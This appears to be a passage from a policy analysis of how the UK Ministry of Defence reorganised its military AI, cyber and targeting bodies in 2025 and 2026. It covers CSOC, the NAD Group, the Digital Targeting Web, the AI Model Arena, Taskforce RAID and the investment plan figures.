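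Some of the means of checking were also missing. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) credit the MOD with detailed guidance on ethics, but that June its leaders still listed a legal and ethical framework for AI as something to develop. They also planned to work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore ways to evaluate any model from any supplier quickly. Faster checks would help with the tension.

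British defence figures differed in 2026 over human involvement in military AI. The MP and former commando Al Carns reportedly told the Financial Times that Britain needed to be able to take the human "out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about keeping a human in it. The quotation comes from a blog's repost of an article, *UK needs autonomous killer weapons* (2026). In November the head of the RAF, Sir Harv Smyth, said technology must enhance human judgement, not replace it, according to Forces News' *AI great, but human involvement will always be needed*.

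Hockenhull came closest to addressing the problem in his interview with The Record, after he had retired. He asked whether he would take action that might kill someone based on another country's information, trusting that its process was sound. "If the missile's inbound, there may be no time for a second check," he said. He said Britain already accepted this with some close partners and would have to do so "on a much larger scale". He was talking about allies' data and did not mention AI, but an officer who acts on a warning from an AI system has to rely on earlier checks in much the same way. His example was defensive, and he did not say what a commander should do when the target is a building and there is time to check again.

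## The 2025 reorganisation and where the AI bodies went

In 2025 the MOD renamed Hockenhull's command and put it in charge of cyber warfare for the armed forces, which gave him authority over how the services find and attack targets. The MOD also moved Defence Digital, which ran the networks the services would use to do this, out of his command and into a new procurement group. The DAIC moved with it. The two changes are easy to confuse because both belonged to a programme called Defence Reform and both passed a milestone on 1 July.

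### The cyber command that became a force

On 2 June 2025 the Ministry of Defence published the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), a plan for changing the armed forces by 2035. The reviewers recommended creating a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command "within Strategic Command" to cover computer networks and the radio spectrum. It would start work by the end of the year.

The new command's task was "cohering, but not executing" military action in this domain, on the model of UK Space Command. The Navy, Army and RAF would keep their own cyber and jamming units, but the command would set their priorities, standards and training to prevent duplicated work. As an exception, the reviewers also wanted it to direct defensive cyber operations. The National Cyber Force would remain responsible for attacks, and the command would be its single military customer, telling it what the military needed.

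*Defence Reform* (2025), a written statement to the UK Parliament on 1 July, announced that the whole of Strategic Command would become CSOC, which it did on 1 September. In November the MOD set up a Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force inside CSOC. This force appears to be the proposed command under another name, because Hockenhull described it at the DSEI arms fair in September as something the SDR had announced.

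Hockenhull said the new force would be separate from the National Cyber Force, which he oversaw jointly with the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It would lead the protection of military networks and help the services operate despite enemy jamming. Companies would take over some technical work so that military staff could spend more time on operations.

### The move to the NAD Group

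The National Armaments Director Group (NAD Group) brings the MOD's buying, research, innovation, logistics and digital work under one official. The MOD set it up on 31 March 2025, according to *National Armaments Director Group*, a written answer by the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025).

Sources disagree about when Defence Digital joined. Ministers listed it among the group's members on 1 April, in an earlier statement also published as UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025), and the UK Defence Journal reported that month that it had formally joined. But the ministers' statement gave the CIO until 1 July to move, and in June the SDR still described Defence Digital's transfer as yet to happen. The best evidence is a later answer under the same heading, *National Armaments Director Group* (2025), in which Pollard said that Defence Digital moved on 1 July 2025. Ministers announced Strategic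 Command's new name that day without mentioning that the command was losing its digital organisation.

There seems to be no separate published date for the DAIC's move. By 10 November 2025, the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* described the centre as part of the department's Digital Function, inside the NAD Group. The DAIC most likely moved with Defence Digital, which had been its only link to Hockenhull.

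Some official web pages still show the old structure, and the new names are confusing. The group's own Ministry of Defence (MOD) page, *National Armaments Director Group*, gives Defence Digital's new name as "National Armaments Digital and Data". Another MOD page calls the DAIC the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre". The name could reflect a wider remit, or someone may have confused the centre with the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the policy team in head office.

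The transfer probably made the DAIC easier to manage. Dstl and DE&S, the two partners that had been outside Hockenhull's command, also joined the NAD Group, so for the first time one official below the ministers could settle disagreements among all three.

The centre's main announcement that autumn was the AI Model Arena, a pilot system for comparing companies' AI models on military tasks. It was meant to assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, and give each supplier feedback. The results would help the MOD choose models for closer examination, with fuller testing to follow before deployment. The arena would also show companies the MOD's priority uses for AI. The DAIC developed it with Advai, a British AI company, and a government investment fund, after the Royal Navy tried a similar side-by-side test. The DAIC aimed to have it running by March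 2026.

### What Hockenhull kept

CSOC kept special forces, intelligence and most of Strategic Command's other organisations. Besides Defence Digital, it lost Defence Support, the logistics organisation, which had moved to the NAD Group on 1 April.

It also lost much of the integrating role that Sanders had wanted for it. The reforms moved force design, concept development and wargaming to a Military Strategic Headquarters led by the Chief of the Defence Staff, who for the first time commanded the heads of the Navy, Army and RAF. The Defence Committee had recommended something close to this in January, but it had wanted Strategic Command to make AI coherent across the services. The SDR instead gave the CIO authority over common technical standards.

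Hockenhull had said AI was already helping the intelligence part of his command. But the reviewers found that Defence Intelligence had about 500 fewer people than in 2019, although demand for its work was rising, and that its digital programmes had undergone "significant cuts and deferments". They recommended joining Defence Intelligence with the services' own intelligence units to form the Military Intelligence Services, which the MOD set up within CSOC in December 2025.

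Hockenhull's most important gain was responsibility for targeting, which means finding things to attack, deciding whether to attack them and choosing how. He told DSEI that CSOC now had "lead command responsibility for targeting" across defence. That responsibility came with the job of delivering the Digital Targeting Web, which he gave to the command's Integrated Warfare Centre.

### From sensor to weapon

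The Digital Targeting Web is a plan to connect the equipment and people that the MOD calls sensors, deciders and effectors. An effector is anything that acts on a target, such as a missile, a jammer or a cyber operation.

A sensor such as a satellite, drone or ship's radar detects a target first. Under the old arrangements, its data could easily stay with the service that owned the sensor. Hockenhull described defence's targeting and command systems as "currently fragmented".

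The data then has to reach people and software outside that service. The SDR proposes to do this with the secret cloud and a "data fabric", which lets users find and combine information held in different places and formats. Common standards would save much of the work of connecting systems. Connecting ten types of sensor separately to ten types of weapon takes a hundred links, but if all twenty use the same standard, each needs only one connection to the shared system.

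Software then combines the reports. Machine learning can compare the satellite image with an intercepted radio signal, assess whether both come from the same launcher, and flag the launcher to an officer ahead of less urgent finds. The web uses AI most at this stage, and a busy officer would find mistakes here hardest to spot.

A commander decides whether to attack and with what, and the order and the target's position then go to whoever controls the chosen weapon. In the SDR's example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a target, and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. The benefits are speed and a wider choice of weapons, since the Army might find a launcher when only the RAF has a weapon close enough to hit it.

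Much of the web existed as separate projects before the SDR. Hockenhull listed the Army's ASGARD and RAPSTONE, the Navy's Strike Net and the RAF's NEXUS as components, along with projects in his own command. ASGARD and NEXUS both support commanders' decisions. NEXUS is cloud-based and uses AI, including in air defence. RAPSTONE is a programme for getting more lethal equipment to the Army quickly, so it mainly contributes weapons. The Navy's part is less clear because its name varies between sources. Its project was called EVE in the SDR and Strike Net in Hockenhull's speech three months later, and by 2026 the MOD was writing of a "Maritime Fighting Web".

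In July 2026 a defence minister told MPs that ASGARD, NEXUS and another project, BOYD, "are being actively aligned to common standards and processes" (UK Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026). This alignment, the central technical task, was therefore still under way ten months after Hockenhull's speech.

### Why there was no single contract

Hockenhull told companies at DSEI not to expect a contract "to do" the Digital Targeting Web. He called it an ecosystem of infrastructure, products and services, and said it would not be "a software suite from one supplier". He said the MOD would make a series of smaller investments, starting at once, with significantly more in 2027.

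His reasoning is sound. The services already had systems in use or development. Replacing them all with one company's product would have been slow and expensive, and would have created the vendor lock-in he had warned about in 2023. Buying systems separately to common standards lets the MOD replace a poor image-recognition tool without replacing the network that carries the images.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside the MOD can easily tell whether the web is late. The reviewers wanted it delivered in 2027, and Hockenhull said it would transform Britain's ability to fight by 2030. In *Military Intelligence*, Pollard (2026) refused in January to give a date for "full" implementation, because targeting would need "constant evolution". Most software needs the same, but his refusal leaves Parliament with little to measure the MOD against.

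In a December 2025 answer headed *Military Intelligence*, Pollard (2025) said the MOD had signed no contracts for the web's capabilities and equipment since 16 June, only short-term ones for help with planning. The following month, in another answer headed *Military Intelligence* (2026), he said a first version was due in 2026 and would digitise "selected targeting processes". Hockenhull therefore spent his last months in command preparing the web and left most of the building to his successor.

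### Relying on the NAD Group

Hockenhull was now "on point to Ministers" for a system that relied largely on technology others provided. Within the NAD Group, the CIO set the technical standards and provided the networks, data services and secret cloud, while the DAIC supplied AI expertise and tools. The National Armaments Director held the investment budget, and the Chief of the Defence Staff's headquarters held the money for running operations and keeping forces ready.

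There is a good case for this split, because a commander who will use a system should be better than an IT department at specifying what it must do, and a digital organisation that serves everyone should not favour one command. The MOD also gave CSOC authority to integrate the services' targeting work, which was stronger than Strategic Command's power in 2024 to "pronounce" on poor integration.

But CSOC could now suffer from delays it had no power to fix. The secret cloud and the Digital Backbone had already run late under Hockenhull. If the cloud slipped again, he could press the NAD Group to hurry but could no longer give its digital staff orders. The group's director, Rupert Pearce, joined the MOD in October 2025, and Defence Online reported that the department did not declare the group fully established until 13 April 2026, after Hockenhull had left.

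### Whether the new name meant much

*Britain brings together cyber and EW. Australia, take note* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, says the change "doesn't reflect much restructuring" but is a significant statement of priorities. This is a fair description of the renaming, since CSOC kept most of what Strategic Command had held. It would be wrong about the reforms as a whole, because Defence Digital had left sixteen days before the article appeared and the Chief of the Defence Staff had gained command of the services.

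Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) was more enthusiastic, calling the plan for a unified cyber command a potential "paradigm shift". But it warned that the command might turn out to be a "symbolic gesture" unless it could recruit scarce specialists, connect old systems to new ones and persuade organisations with different cultures to cooperate. RUSI's *The Time-Crunch for CyberEM Command’s Challenges* focused on money. The Army had promised four years earlier to double its electronic warfare capability, and the article warned that there was still a long way to go.

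In a blog post marking its first 100 days, Cyber & Specialist Operations Command (2025) called the transition "more than just a change of name" and "a fundamental evolution" in how defence organises itself. Much of the evidence in the post doesn't support this. A translation app for medics and a remote medical consultation system are useful, but Strategic Command could have introduced both under its old name. The new cyber force and the lead on targeting are much better evidence, and they show that something did change.

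The post also put CSOC's strength at 26,000 people on 130 sites. Six days later the Ministry of Defence gave a much lower count, which suggests that the size of the new command was not entirely settled.

### Money and AI after Hockenhull

Magowan took over in March 2026. On 30 June the MOD set out its spending in the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026). The plan gives these figures for the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030:

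| Area | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| Digital Backbone | £5.5 billion |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion |
| Cyber and electromagnetic domain | £2.5 billion |
| Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce | £100 million |
| Project FRONTIER, for AI tools that support decisions | £100 million |
| AI to help Army commanders decide | £80 million |
| AI for underwater surveillance | £20 million |

Other published totals differ. techUK told its members that a £420 million top-up brought the Digital Backbone to £1.8 billion, and that the web would get £740 million on top of £1 billion agreed after the SDR. techUK seems to have mistaken the web's total for the Backbone's. The plan lists the £420 million and £740 million as selected investments. A minister confirmed in July that the £420 million is part of the wider Backbone programme and pays for four measures to make it more resilient, including against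 cyber attack, according to UK Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). The £740 million is probably part of the web's £1.8 billion, since it and the earlier £1 billion add up to nearly that amount.

The web has substantial funding, but the Backbone, which the NAD Group is responsible for delivering, gets three times as much. In August the Ministry of Defence announced in *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* that Dan Rodenhurst would lead more than 3,000 digital, data, cyber and technology specialists. His job includes making the most of the investment in both the Backbone and the web. The MOD has now promised a first defence-wide version of the overdue secret cloud later in 2026.

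By then there was another military AI body, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), which the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had launched on 10 June to get AI tools to the armed forces quickly. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, who promised in the UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* that it was "not just another piece of window dressing". The taskforce is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls, but must still follow the MOD's AI policies and assurance processes. It works in sprints of six to nine months on four problems: combining intelligence, understanding the electromagnetic environment, automating military planning and controlling swarms of drones.

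The first two are in CSOC's own field. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* lists CSOC among its related organisations, but the taskforce answers to the Chief of the Defence Staff, not to Magowan. It can therefore settle arguments between the services more easily than the DAIC could with a one-star head. It also adds another organisation to a field that MPs and companies had already found confusing.

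The MOD tried to clarify the DAIC's place by confirming it in the investment plan as "Defence's enduring centre for AI delivery", a firmer commitment than the centre had received before. techUK hoped this would bring the DAIC closer to becoming the recognised authority for checking that military AI is dependable, which its members had wanted. But the plan's list of AI investments includes no separate sum for the centre, so other programmes will have to fund much of its delivery.
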